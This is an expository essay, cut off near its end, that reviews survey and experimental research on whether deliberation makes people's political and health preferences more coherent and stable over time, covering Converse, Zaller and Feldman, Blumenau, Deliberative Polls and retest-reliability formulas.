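# Whether Deliberation Makes Individual Preferences More Coherent and Stable

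## What it means for preferences to be coherent and stable

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons and evidence for competing options, alone or in discussion with others. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people often contradict themselves when asked what they want. One hope is that deliberation reduces these contradictions by making preferences more coherent and stable. Coherence is how well one person's answers fit together at one time. Stability is how much a person's underlying preference stays the same over time.

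Ruth, an invented respondent, answers a survey about crime. In March she agrees that courts should send more burglars to prison. In April she disagrees, though nothing has changed in the news or in her own life. She also wants more police, lower taxes and less government borrowing. She says preventing reoffending matters most and believes that prison hardens people, yet she chooses longer sentences over rehabilitation. Finally, the interviewer asks her to compare three ways to spend a town's safety budget, two at a time. She prefers police patrols to street lighting, street lighting to a youth club, and the youth club to police patrols.

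### Four kinds of consistency

Ruth's change of answer between March and April is a failure of test-retest reliability, which is how closely repeated answers agree when the underlying preference has not changed. If a burglar had broken into her house in between, she might have changed her mind, in which case her answers would not measure reliability.

Her wishes about police, taxes and borrowing show weak constraint, the political scientist Philip Converse's term for the degree to which opinions on one issue predict opinions on others. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used nearly the same budget example and noted that American adults who wanted more welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes. But he thought that logic accounts for very little constraint. The Shakers combined celibacy and plain dress with a passion for labour-saving machinery,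 which surprises anyone who expects them to resemble the Amish but involves no contradiction. Opinions with high constraint are predictable but not necessarily well founded.

Ruth's preference for long prison sentences fails on value-policy consistency, which is how well a person's policy choices follow from their stated values and beliefs. A consideration is any value, belief or reason that bears on a choice. Ruth may have one that nobody asked about, such as a belief that victims deserve to see an offender punished, which would make her choice consistent. A measure of value-policy consistency can therefore misjudge people if its list of considerations is incomplete.

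Her budget choices violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This is the only one of the four tests we can apply without deciding what her answers mean, because no ranking of the three options fits all her choices.

Contradictions like these are a practical problem for a preference learner, a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons. Developers use such systems to tune language models on people's judgements of paired answers. A typical learner gives each option a score and predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option more often. To fit Ruth's choices, patrols would have to score above lighting, lighting above the youth club, and the youth club above patrols, which is impossible. Her reversal on burglars is a different problem, because her two answers alone do not show whether the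 March answer was a mistake, the April answer was, or she is of two minds.

### No opinion, or a badly measured one

Researchers have disputed for sixty years how coherent and stable ordinary voters' preferences are. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate. He measured how well one opinion predicted another, with 0 meaning that it was no help. The average association between domestic issues was .53 for the candidates and .23 for the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was .25 for the candidates and .11 for the public.

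He then compared the same citizens' answers across three interviews, held about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. People's answers in the first interview also predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. This was surprising because ordinary changes of mind accumulate, so agreement should be weaker over four years than over two.

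Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If a share *s* of the public is fixed and the rest are equally likely to choose either side each time, the share on the same side both times is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, whatever the interval. If thirteen in twenty people are on the same side both times, *s* is 0.3. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful opinion on issues that politicians have fought over for years.

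Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the survey questions. He treated each answer as a true opinion plus an error caused by vague wording and response categories. When he estimated this error and corrected for it in Converse's study, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also pointed out that the congressional sample had received differently worded questions, which weakens the comparison between politicians and the public.

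In the standard correction for measurement error, the observed correlation between two opinions equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities. If the true correlation is .8 and each question has a reliability of .5, the observed correlation is .4. So if people answer more carefully after a discussion, measured constraint rises, even if nobody has connected issues that were separate before.

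Converse anticipated the objection and argued that reliability depends on the respondent as well as the question. When people had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, their answers to the same supposedly bad questions were nearly as stable as people's reports of their party loyalty. His reply is good but not decisive, because people who follow an issue may also be more likely to find a vague question clear.

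Later work has advanced this argument but not settled it. Zaller and Feldman (1992) noted that in panels with three or more interviews, almost all the instability is random fluctuation, with little systematic change. This pattern does not identify the source of the randomness. They proposed that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

In 2019 Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this more sharply in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*. They averaged four economic questions from a 1972–76 American panel, which should cancel much of the error Achen described, and then split respondents by whether they knew where the presidential candidates stood. Opinions in the two years correlated at .88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and at .36 among people who got all four wrong. Bad wording alone can't easily explain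 a gap that large, since everyone answered the same questions. Across several panels, Freeder and colleagues estimated that only 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

The most recent study, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King 2026), rejects both explanations. Jenke and King asked people to make the same choice between two options twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent gave different answers, compared with the 50 percent that random answers would produce. Improving the wording of four questions from the American National Election Study made no significant difference. Jenke and King attribute a large part of the instability to randomness in human choice. If a person picks an option with probability *p* each time, two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and if everyone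 were alike, 23 percent would correspond to a *p* of about 0.87. On this account, Ruth could lean quite firmly towards prison for burglars and still give a different answer in April.

What deliberation could do for her depends on which account is right. If Converse is right, it has to create a preference where she had none. If Achen is right, she already has a preference, and deliberation might help only by making the question clearer. If Jenke and King are right, some inconsistency will remain however much she deliberates.

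### One person or a whole group

Converse's .23 is a correlation across people, and he warned that such correlations can never be used to comment "incisively upon the belief structures of individuals". A man might oppose both abortion and the death penalty because he thinks all killing is wrong. In a country where most opponents of abortion favour the death penalty, he lowers the correlation between the two issues. If a weekend of discussion persuades him to support the death penalty while he keeps his principle, the correlation rises, even though he has become less coherent by his own standards. If everyone who changes is like him, the group's views become more strongly correlated without any individual becoming more coherent.

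Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, followed people in the Netherlands and the United States over periods from six months to ten years. They examined whether people who score high on one attitude also score high on another, and whether one person's attitudes move together over time. The between-person correlations were larger than the within-person ones, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. Correlations from the usual one-off survey mostly reflected differences between people.

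Converse considered whether ordinary citizens might have coherent but idiosyncratic belief systems, which correlations across the public would not reveal. He rejected the idea because people's answers were so unstable over time. That inference holds only if the opinions themselves were unstable, which Achen denied.

Researchers have tried to measure coherence in individuals. Barton and Parsons (1977), in *Measuring Belief System Structure*, proposed an early index of individual belief consistency, and *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) uses a newer method, the conceptual similarity task, to chart how one person's attitudes connect. Another approach is to change one belief and see whether others change too. This tests what Converse called dynamic constraint, in which a change in one belief requires a compensating change elsewhere. Most surveys capture static constraint, which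 is only the ability to predict one opinion from another. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, report that, by this static measure, the public seems more constrained now than in Converse's day, though ordinary voters' opinions on different policies still correlate only weakly.

Of the tests Ruth failed, transitivity applies directly to one person. Value-policy consistency can too, when a researcher compares her choices with her own stated values. Single-peakedness concerns whether a group's rankings fit along one common line, so it applies only to groups.

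### How a Deliberative Poll works

Much of the evidence on discussion comes from the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, brief its members, bring them together to hold moderated discussions and question experts, and then survey them again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 of these events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

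The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe it in detail in *Considered Opinions*. They drew electors at random from forty British constituencies and interviewed 869 of them, a response rate of 74 percent. They invited everyone they interviewed to a weekend in Manchester, offering expenses, a good hotel and £50, and 301 people came. In the weeks before the event, participants received a booklet that set out the main proposals on crime, with arguments for and against.

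The working sessions lasted a little over eleven hours. After a short opening on Friday evening, participants spent three and a half hours of Saturday in randomly assigned small groups, with trained moderators leading the discussion. They then questioned panels of experts for three hours and returned to their groups for another hour. On Sunday they questioned members of parliament from the three main parties for two hours and met in their groups for a final hour. They then filled in the same questionnaire on crime policy as before.

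Luskin and colleagues call this a quasi-experiment. The treatment is everything between the two questionnaires, including the weeks when people who knew they were going began to read the news more closely and talk to their families. Fishkin and Luskin describe a later event that added a questionnaire on arrival, which can help separate the effects of the preparation from those of the weekend itself. The Manchester poll also had no randomly assigned control group. Several later polls interviewed a separate random sample at about the time of the final questionnaire. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a poll held in October 2025, compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls.

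In Manchester, interviewers asked participants about their values only once, before the event, because the organisers expected those values to change little. Researchers assessing coherence can therefore test whether people's policy answers moved towards their earlier values, but not whether their values shifted to fit their policy answers.

The headline results of these polls are group totals. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports that in a poll of 175 Pennsylvania voters, support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 percent. At least a quarter of the voters must have changed their answer, and possibly many more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The totals don't show whether anyone's view on visas now fitted their other views better.

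### Two readings of the same result

Suppose Ruth attends a weekend of deliberation and comes home with answers that agree with one another. Deliberation may have uncovered or built a preference that she would stand by. This is roughly the organisers' view. The Stanford lab holds that the changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement.

An experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, which Converse recounts, gives the idea some support. McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without telling them that the parts were connected or what to conclude. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were measurably less inconsistent. The result also suggests that answering the same questions twice can raise consistency without any discussion, an effect that a control sample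 answering only once would miss.

On the other reading, the order among a person's opinions comes from outside the person. Converse argued that beliefs mostly spread in "packages", and that people can learn which opinions go together without learning why. Freeder and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, since knowledge of the packages was associated with stable opinions mainly among people who agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues leave the causal direction open, since some people adopt their party's positions, while others care about an issue first and then find out where the parties stand.

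The booklet, experts and moderators in a Deliberative Poll also supply a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Balanced materials only partly guard against the influence of framing. A booklet can be fair to both sides of a choice between tougher punishment and better rehabilitation and still lead readers to think those are the only options for crime policy.

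Both readings predict that Ruth's answers will be more consistent on Sunday afternoon, so finding that they are doesn't favor either one. The first reading would gain support if her new answers followed from values she had stated before anyone briefed her, and if she still gave those answers months later. The second would gain support if a different, equally balanced booklet had led her to a different but equally consistent set of opinions.

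## Whether more thought makes repeated answers agree

In March Ruth wanted courts to send more burglars to prison, but in April she did not. The least deliberation could do for her is make her answers to the same question agree. An influential theory of survey answers predicts that thinking harder should make repeated answers agree more and strengthen the measured links between issues. Two experiments on solitary thought found little sign of either effect. The question is still open for group deliberation, because researchers have rarely surveyed participants often enough to answer it.

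### Answers as samples of considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) turn their idea of conflicting considerations into a model by adding two assumptions. The first is that people answer by averaging the considerations on their mind at the time. The second is that which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, though those people have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. Zaller developed the idea further in a book published the same year, and the model usually goes by his name.

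One of their respondents, a teacher, told an interviewer in May that schools were in crisis and that government needed to spend much more. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher need not have changed any belief in between. On Zaller's account, the teacher held both considerations all along and happened to think of a different one in each interview.

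Suppose that four in five of Ruth's considerations favour prison for burglars. If she answers from a single consideration drawn at random, her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. If she draws three and goes with the majority, she favours prison about 90 percent of the time, and her two answers agree 81 percent of the time. The two cases differ only in how many considerations she consults.

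Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, gives a general model. In this model, each consideration pushes a person towards one side with some strength, and those strengths have variance σ². If the person averages *J* independently drawn considerations, the variance of the answer is σ²/*J*. Drawing more considerations therefore brings the answer closer to the average of everything the person has in mind, which the model treats as the underlying preference.

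Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences between people. If underlying preferences across a population have a variance of 1, and the chance element in each answer also has a variance of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Two rounds of answers would then correlate at 0.50 even if nobody's underlying preference had changed.

The same noise lowers the observed correlations between views on different issues, so a true correlation of 0.6 between views on burglary and welfare is measured as 0.30. If everyone consults twice as many considerations, the noise variance falls to 0.5, reliability rises to 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the observed correlation rises to 0.40, even though no one's beliefs have changed.

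| Considerations consulted | Noise variance | Reliability | Observed correlation (true value 0.6) | Spread of answers (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *J* | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| 2*J* | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 4*J* | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.12 |

With less noise, fewer people give extreme answers by accident, so answers should also bunch together slightly even if no one has become more moderate (last column).

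In this model, constraint can also rise without extra thought if something brings the same consideration to mind for every question. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which people first said what they associated with liberals or conservatives, or placed themselves on a liberal–conservative scale. Their later answers to policy questions were more consistent with one another, but only if they already leaned liberal or conservative.

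Zaller and Feldman found good evidence that people are ambivalent. When they asked respondents to say what came to mind about an issue before answering, about three quarters showed some sign of conflict over the two interviews. People with conflicting thoughts also gave less stable answers. Among respondents who answered first and explained afterwards, those whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews repeated their answer about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 59 percent for those whose remarks were evenly split. The evenly split group had only 7 to 11 people on each issue.

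Zaller and Feldman's data give some reason to doubt that thinking longer will help. Conflict among a person's remarks predicted instability when the researchers counted both interviews together, but conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing. The teacher, for example, sounded perfectly sure both times. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once people see a question one way, as being about bloated government, for instance, they find it hard to think of the other.

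If so, considerations drawn in one sitting are not independent. When every pair correlates at *c*, the variance of the average of *J* considerations is σ²(1 + (*J* − 1)*c*)/*J*. With *c* at 0.5, averaging four considerations cuts the variance to 0.625σ², compared with 0.25σ² if they were independent, and further thought cannot take it below 0.5σ². Ruth could spend an hour listing reasons that all come from her fear of burglars. Five minutes with a neighbour who has worked in a prison might make her answer more reliable than that hour would, which is one reason not to assume that solitary thought and group discussion have the same effects.

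### Reasons that come after the answer

In a rival family of models, people answer first and find their reasons afterwards. Blumenau traces these models to the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber and the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, among others. In these models, Ruth hears the word "burglar", feels angry and says prison. Asked why, she mentions deterrence and the victims. These reasons are sincere, but they did not produce her answer, and if she had another minute she would mostly find more reasons for the same one.

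On this view, asking people for reasons should have little effect on the stability or constraint of their opinions. It might make them more confident, or even more extreme, since someone who has just listed six arguments for prison may decide that her first reaction was too mild. Zaller's model instead predicts that the spread of opinion will narrow as people average over more considerations.

Both models can explain the unstable and loosely connected opinions found in ordinary surveys, because both treat most answers as quick judgements formed on the spot. Their predictions differ only when someone makes people think longer before answering.

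### Two experiments in stopping to think

In a 1987 telephone survey, Zaller and Feldman tested whether thinking before answering makes people's repeated answers agree more. Interviewers questioned 457 Americans in May and 360 of them again in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. A random half of the sample had to stop and think before answering. On job guarantees, for example, they said what came to mind about government ensuring a good standard of living, and then about letting people get ahead on their own. The other half answered first and then described what they had been thinking. The stop-and-think group averaged 3.7 codable remarks per issue, compared with 2.9 in the other group.

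Zaller and Feldman correlated people's May and June answers on each of the three issues, separately for those with low, middle and high political awareness. In eight of the nine comparisons, answers were less stable among the people who had stopped to think. Among the least politically aware, the correlation on job guarantees was .45 for those who stopped to think and .68 for those who did not.

A flaw in the experiment weakens this evidence against the model. Interviewers offered a "no interest" option only to people who answered first. In that group, 38 percent of the least aware respondents gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent in the stop-and-think group. The answer-first group therefore lost many of the people with the weakest views, which would make its answers look more stable whatever effect thinking has. The samples were also small, with 29 to 62 people in each cell.

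The results for constraint were more encouraging. Among the most politically aware two fifths of the sample, general ideology predicted answers to the three questions twice as strongly after people had stopped to think. The flaw made this effect harder to detect, so this finding deserves more weight than the others. Among the least aware two fifths, the link with ideology weakened slightly, well within the range of chance. Zaller concluded in his book that these predictions "cannot be said to have been adequately tested".

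Thirty years later, Blumenau ran a much larger test in Britain. In January 2022 a panel company surveyed 3,010 people, asking each for a position on four of six issues: unemployment support, the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage, zero-hours contracts, transgender rights and offensive speech. A random half first had to write down their reasons, with instructions to think very carefully and give as many as possible. Both groups then chose from the same five options on each issue, which for tax ranged from ten percentage points below the current top rate to fifteen above it.

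In May and June, 2,545 of these people answered again, and those who had written reasons the first time wrote reasons again. Blumenau added 1,438 new people, also randomly divided, to check whether any effect on constraint would appear in a fresh sample.

People who gave reasons did think for longer. The median reason-giver spent 69 seconds on the screen that introduced each issue, compared with 6 seconds for the median respondent in the control group. The reasons were mostly short, with a median of 15 to 22 words depending on the issue, but they were relevant, and supporters and opponents of a policy used predictably different words.

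People who gave reasons did not have more stable answers. The average correlation between a person's answers in the two waves was 0.007 higher among them, with a 95 percent interval from −0.039 to 0.049. Their answers on zero-hours contracts were less stable. Giving reasons also did not help people who normally pay little attention to politics, who should have had the most to gain from bringing more considerations to mind.

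Blumenau's interval excludes a gain as large as the one in the worked example, where doubling the number of considerations raised the correlation between two rounds of answers from 0.50 to 0.67. That gain of 0.17 is more than three times the interval's upper end of 0.049. From the same starting point, a gain of 0.049 would mean that people had consulted only about a fifth more considerations, despite spending more than ten times as long.

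Real changes of opinion in the four or five months between waves would shrink any gain, but not enough to explain the result. If such changes cut both correlations by a fifth, doubling the considerations should still add 0.13. A more serious worry is that writing reasons might make answers more precise but also lead people to change their minds more often, so that the two effects cancel out. Researchers can check this with constraint, the correlation between issues, because they measure it within a single wave. If writing reasons removes noise, constraint should rise at once.

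In the original sample, the average correlation across the fifteen pairs of issues was higher among respondents who gave reasons, by 0.086 in January (interval 0.013 to 0.149) and by 0.100 in the second wave (0.019 to 0.175). But in the fresh sample the difference was only 0.005 (−0.067 to 0.090). A real effect between these figures is possible, but the second wave of the original sample is weak support for it because it re-interviewed the same people.

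The pattern of gains also doesn't fit a fall in noise. Noise shrinks every correlation proportionally, so removing it should add most to the pairs of issues that are most closely related. Before the survey, Blumenau picked three pairs he expected to share reasons, such as the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts. These pairs showed no gain in either sample. The largest gain in January, 0.334, was between transgender rights and zero-hours contracts, and it is hard to think of a reason that would connect someone's views on the two.

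In the worked example, doubling the number of considerations narrows the spread of answers by about 13 percent. But Blumenau found no reliable difference between the groups, in either sample, in how far answers lay from their group's average.

Blumenau concludes that the results fit better with instinctive, emotional reactions than with sampling. They are strong evidence against the simplest version of Zaller's model, in which a minute's thought brings fresh, independent considerations to mind. But he points out that reasons could still cause opinions if people consult much the same ones every time, because asking for them would then change nothing. Considerations that all come from one frame of mind would produce a similar result. Zaller has since acknowledged that his 1992 model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. The experiment did not measure how confident people felt,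 which is where the rival model most clearly predicts an effect.

It also left out most of what happens in a Deliberative Poll, since nobody gave Blumenau's respondents new information or argued with them. Blumenau describes an experiment by Minozzi and colleagues that did compare public with private deliberation and also found only limited effects of the private kind, though it measured outcomes such as knowledge and civic attitudes rather than the quality of people's opinions.

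### When giving reasons makes answers worse

Zaller and Feldman summarise earlier experiments in which the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to explain why they held an attitude. Explaining made the attitudes people reported a poorer guide to their behaviour, especially when they knew little about the subject. Blumenau adds that analysing reasons can change what people choose and how satisfied they are with it later. Most of this research concerns consumer goods and other matters outside politics.

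Wilson also assumes that people sample considerations, but not that a larger sample is more representative. In his explanation, some considerations are easy to put into words and others are mostly feelings. A person who has to give reasons relies too heavily on the first kind and reports an attitude based on them. Someone choosing between two flats might talk herself into the one with the shorter commute and better storage, although she had felt happier in the other.

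This matters for any study that relies on retests. In the population described earlier, doubling the considerations cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.5. Suppose that giving reasons also shifts each person's answer by a different amount, with a variance of 0.5 across people and no relation to their original preferences. The original preference then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.50, of the variance in answers, the same share as before anyone gave reasons. But if each person's shift recurs whenever they give reasons, their answers on two occasions will correlate at 0.75, up from 0.50. The answers have become much more repeatable but are no closer to what people wanted at the start.

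Whether that is a loss depends on which preference deserves respect. If Ruth's feelings about burglars are a poor guide to what she would defend after reflection, the shift could be an improvement. A retest cannot settle this, because it shows only whether a person gives the same answer again.

Zaller and Feldman thought Wilson's findings might explain their own odd result. People who follow politics closely tend to answer from principle, while others rely more on their feelings, so having to give reasons should disrupt the answers of less politically aware people most. The 1987 data roughly fit this pattern, but the missing "no interest" option would also produce it, and Zaller and Feldman say they cannot tell the two explanations apart. Blumenau found no overall loss of stability, so if giving reasons disrupts political opinions as it does other attitudes, the disruption did not appear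 in his retests.

### Separating noise from a change of mind

Most studies of deliberation question people once before and once after. The correlation between the two sets of answers depends on both how reliable the answers are and how much people's views really changed, and two rounds of answers are not enough to separate these effects.

In a hypothetical case, answers have a reliability of 0.50 before a weekend of discussion and 0.67 after it, and underlying preferences before and after correlate at 0.80. The answers before and after will then correlate at √(0.50 × 0.67) × 0.80, or 0.46. A researcher who sees only this correlation could conclude that the questions are poor and nobody changed their mind, or that the questions are perfect and the discussion persuaded people a great deal. The correlation alone can't show that the answers became more reliable.

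A third round of questions makes it possible to allow for true change, a requirement that Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, builds into the definition of reliability. Write *r*₁₂ for the correlation between the answers in rounds one and two, and so on. If reliability is the same in every round, *r*₁₂ is reliability multiplied by the true stability between rounds one and two, and *r*₂₃ is reliability multiplied by the true stability between rounds two and three. If change in the second interval does not depend on what happened in the first, *r*₁₃ is reliability multiplied by both stabilities. Everything except reliability then cancels:

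reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

With correlations of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.49, reliability is (0.56 × 0.56)/0.49, or 0.64. True stability over each interval is 0.56/0.64, or about 0.88. The textbook chapter *Survey and Response Quality* lists Heise (1969) and Wiley and Wiley (1970) among the sources for such methods.

Agreement in Converse's panel was about as strong over four years as over two, so the formula would count nearly all the inconsistency as noise. It could not show whether Converse or Achen was right about the source of that noise.

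The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, which is a problem when the question is whether deliberation changes it. If reliability differs between rounds, the formula gives only the reliability of the middle round. One survey before an event and two after it can therefore show how reliable answers were just after the event, but not whether their reliability had improved. Assuming a constant amount of error instead doesn't solve the problem, because deliberation is supposed to reduce error.

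Asking people twice before the event and twice after solves this. With four rounds, *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃ gives reliability in the second round, just before the event, and *r*₂₃ × *r*₃₄ / *r*₂₄ gives it in the third, just after. In the invented weekend, if no one changes their mind between the two early rounds or between the two late ones, the early rounds correlate at 0.50, the late rounds at 0.67, and any early round with any late round at 0.46. The formulas then give the correct reliabilities, 0.50 and 0.67.

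A control group has to answer the same four surveys, since practice alone may make answers steadier. If the organisers randomly assign people to deliberate, comparing how closely each group's answers agree across the last two surveys is enough to show an effect on reliability, because the groups should have started out alike. If the controls are a separate sample, the comparison also needs the first two surveys, because people who agree to spend a weekend deliberating may already have firmer opinions.

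The time between surveys also matters. If two surveys are only hours apart, people may remember their answers and repeat them. If they are months apart, opinions may drift back towards where they began. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that they largely did so within ten months of America in One Room, a 2019 national deliberation. This drift breaks the assumption that later changes are unrelated to earlier ones. Suppose that true reliability is 0.67 throughout and that preferences correlate at 0.80 across each interval, but at 0.95 between the first and third rounds because most people have returned to their old view. The formula would then give a reliability of about 0.45. A study could easily report that deliberation had made people's answers noisier when they had only changed their minds and then changed them back.

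### Retests of what health is worth

Health economists have come closest to the right design. They ask members of the public to value states of health on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are worse than dead. In the time trade-off, someone who considers ten years with severe pain as good as seven in full health gives the condition a value of 0.7. In the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. Officials use the averages to decide which treatments are worth paying for.

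Few people have ever considered such trades, so we might expect their answers to become steadier with thought. In *Reliability of health utility measures and a test of values clarification*, Shiell, Hawe and Fletcher (2003) randomly assigned people to a standard interview or one that also encouraged them to reflect, and asked for their valuations three times over five weeks.

*Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006) gives further details of this experiment, which involved 92 members of the Australian public. After the first interview, the reflection group received a booklet that explained the questions and what their own answers implied. They were to reconsider those answers before the next interview. Reliability across the sample was 0.55, and the booklet had no detectable effect.

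Because assignment was random and everyone answered twice after the booklet went out, the design could in principle detect a change in reliability, but the sample was probably too small. If each group had about 46 people, the difference between two such correlations would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the study could easily have missed an improvement from 0.50 to 0.67. There was also some evidence that individuals' answers varied less as the interviews went on. Participants may have been working out what they thought just by answering, in which case the comparison group was deliberating too.

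*Are preferences over health states complete?* (Shiell, Seymour and colleagues, 2000) makes that more plausible. In this earlier study, 42 people valued two health states more than once. Most gave stable answers, but a third changed theirs and said that the interview had prompted them to think more deeply about their values. Shiell and colleagues argue that changes that look like measurement error may sometimes result from reflection. Some participants also reported events between the interviews that had affected their views, but excluding these participants made little difference to the results.

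Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to make preferences unstable. In *Revisiting the axiom of completeness in health care*, Ryan and San Miguel (2003) had people value a supermarket, a dental practice and a bowel cancer screening test on three occasions, three weeks apart. They expected preferences for the screening test to be the least settled, but according to Stein and colleagues, these were, if anything, the most settled.

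When environmental economists ask what people would pay to protect a wetland or a species, some respondents have no formed preference to report. Giving respondents a night to think might help, but if they answer only once afterwards, a higher or lower figure shows that the extra time changed their valuation but doesn't show whether it made the valuation more reliable.

### What groups have added

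There is very little direct evidence on whether group discussion makes answers more reliable. The closest studies surveyed people once before discussion and once after, and most had no control group. They still provide some evidence about which changes look like noise.

In *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019) brought together members of the public in Sheffield in 13 small groups for about two hours each. Participants valued six health states using the time trade-off method. They then scored how each state would affect things such as dignity, independence and relationships, discussed their scores, and valued the states again without seeing their earlier answers. Among the 57 people who completed both rounds, 61 to 82 percent of valuations changed, depending on the state, and most of the changes were at least 0.1. Yet the averages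 hardly moved, because about as many valuations went up as down.

The transcripts contain little evidence that discussion caused these changes. Karimi and colleagues counted 33 disagreements, only five of which ended with someone being persuaded. Across all 13 meetings, they found 11 remarks about a change of mind and 47 expressions of uncertainty. One participant guessed that if the group did the exercise again the next day, "we'd probably all put different numbers". If discussion had reduced noise, the spread of valuations should have narrowed, but it widened for four of the six states.

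Stein and colleagues found that people rarely changed their answers after discussion. They met five times with the same 15 people, who valued 41 descriptions of ill health by the standard gamble, discussed each one and could then revise their valuations. Participants revised 16 of the 441 valuations, or 3.6 percent.

The biggest difference between the two studies may be whether participants could see their original answers. Stein's participants had theirs on paper in front of them and could leave them alone, while Karimi's had to come up with new numbers. The methods and the health states also differed, and some of Stein's group may have kept their first answers to look consistent. Still, the difference between 3.6 percent and around 75 percent suggests that much of the change in Sheffield was imprecision. A control group that revalued the states without discussion would probably have shown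 it too. Retests of the standard gamble in people with hip osteoarthritis, which Stein and colleagues cite, gave reliabilities of only 0.49 to 0.62, with no sign that a longer time between tests made agreement worse.

Other methods have produced clearer shifts. Karimi and colleagues list four studies in which deliberation significantly changed some health valuations. One of them, *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations?* (Robinson and Bryan, 2013), used the person trade-off, which asks how many people in one condition someone would treat instead of a given number in another. Robinson and Bryan point out that changed answers are a sign of poor reliability if people already had preferences, but a product of deliberation if people were still forming them. Karimi and colleagues note that the person trade-off is less reliable than the time trade-off and also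 raises questions of fairness, which give people more to argue about.

When values are openly in dispute, discussion seems to change people's views, not just the noise in their answers. For *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) recruited 60 patients from two general practices in York and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, a fortnight apart, and the patients answered the same questions about health care priorities at the start of the first meeting and the end of the second.

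One question asked whether people who are largely responsible for their own illness should have lower priority. Eighteen of the 60 changed their answer, but the totals hardly changed. Nine went from equal priority to lower priority, and six went the other way. Random error would produce roughly this pattern, since it moves people in both directions at similar rates when overall opinion is steady. A discussion that persuaded a few people on each side would also produce it.

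Another question asked whether each of 21 characteristics, including age, smoking, heavy drinking and illegal drug use, should affect a patient's priority. Here 105 answers changed from higher or lower priority to equal priority and only 17 changed the other way, a difference too large to be explained by chance alone. Many people who had at first wanted to give smokers, drinkers or drug users lower priority no longer did.

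Even this is not evidence of greater reliability. "The same priority" is the middle option on the scale, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that people found clear-cut answers harder to give once they had seen how complicated the choices were. Some may have come to believe firmly in equal treatment, while others may have chosen the middle option because they had become unsure. A third questionnaire a week or two later would have helped to distinguish the two groups, because people with a firm belief should give the same answer again.

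*Does deliberation make a difference?* reports a controlled study of a citizens' panel on health goals and notes that control groups were rare in this field. A control group shows how much answers change without deliberation, which is an advance on the studies in Sheffield and York. But with only one survey before the panel and one after, the study still can't separate unreliable answers from real changes of view in the group that deliberated.

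The missing test need not be expensive, because a Deliberative Poll could run it without extra interviews. Using Jenke and King's method, the poll could ask participants and controls a few of its policy questions twice in each questionnaire, before and after the event. Each person would then answer each of those questions four times. If participants contradicted themselves less often within the second questionnaire than within the first, and controls did not improve as much, that would be direct evidence that discussion makes people's answers more consistent.

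## Whether opinions on different issues fit together better

A person may want more police, lower taxes and less government borrowing. After a weekend of discussion, she might accept a tax rise to pay for the police, or decide that her town has enough already. Either change would make her views on the budget easier to reconcile. Studies of deliberation usually measure constraint across all participants rather than following one person's views in this way. There is some evidence that group discussion helps people organise their beliefs. But constraint can rise without any improvement in reasoning, and could even fall as reasoning improves.

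### Measuring constraint before and after

The simplest measure is the correlation between answers to two questions across participants, taken before and after they deliberate. If the people who want more police become the most willing to pay higher taxes, the correlation rises. Twenty questions make 190 pairs, so researchers either count how many correlations rose and fell or average them.

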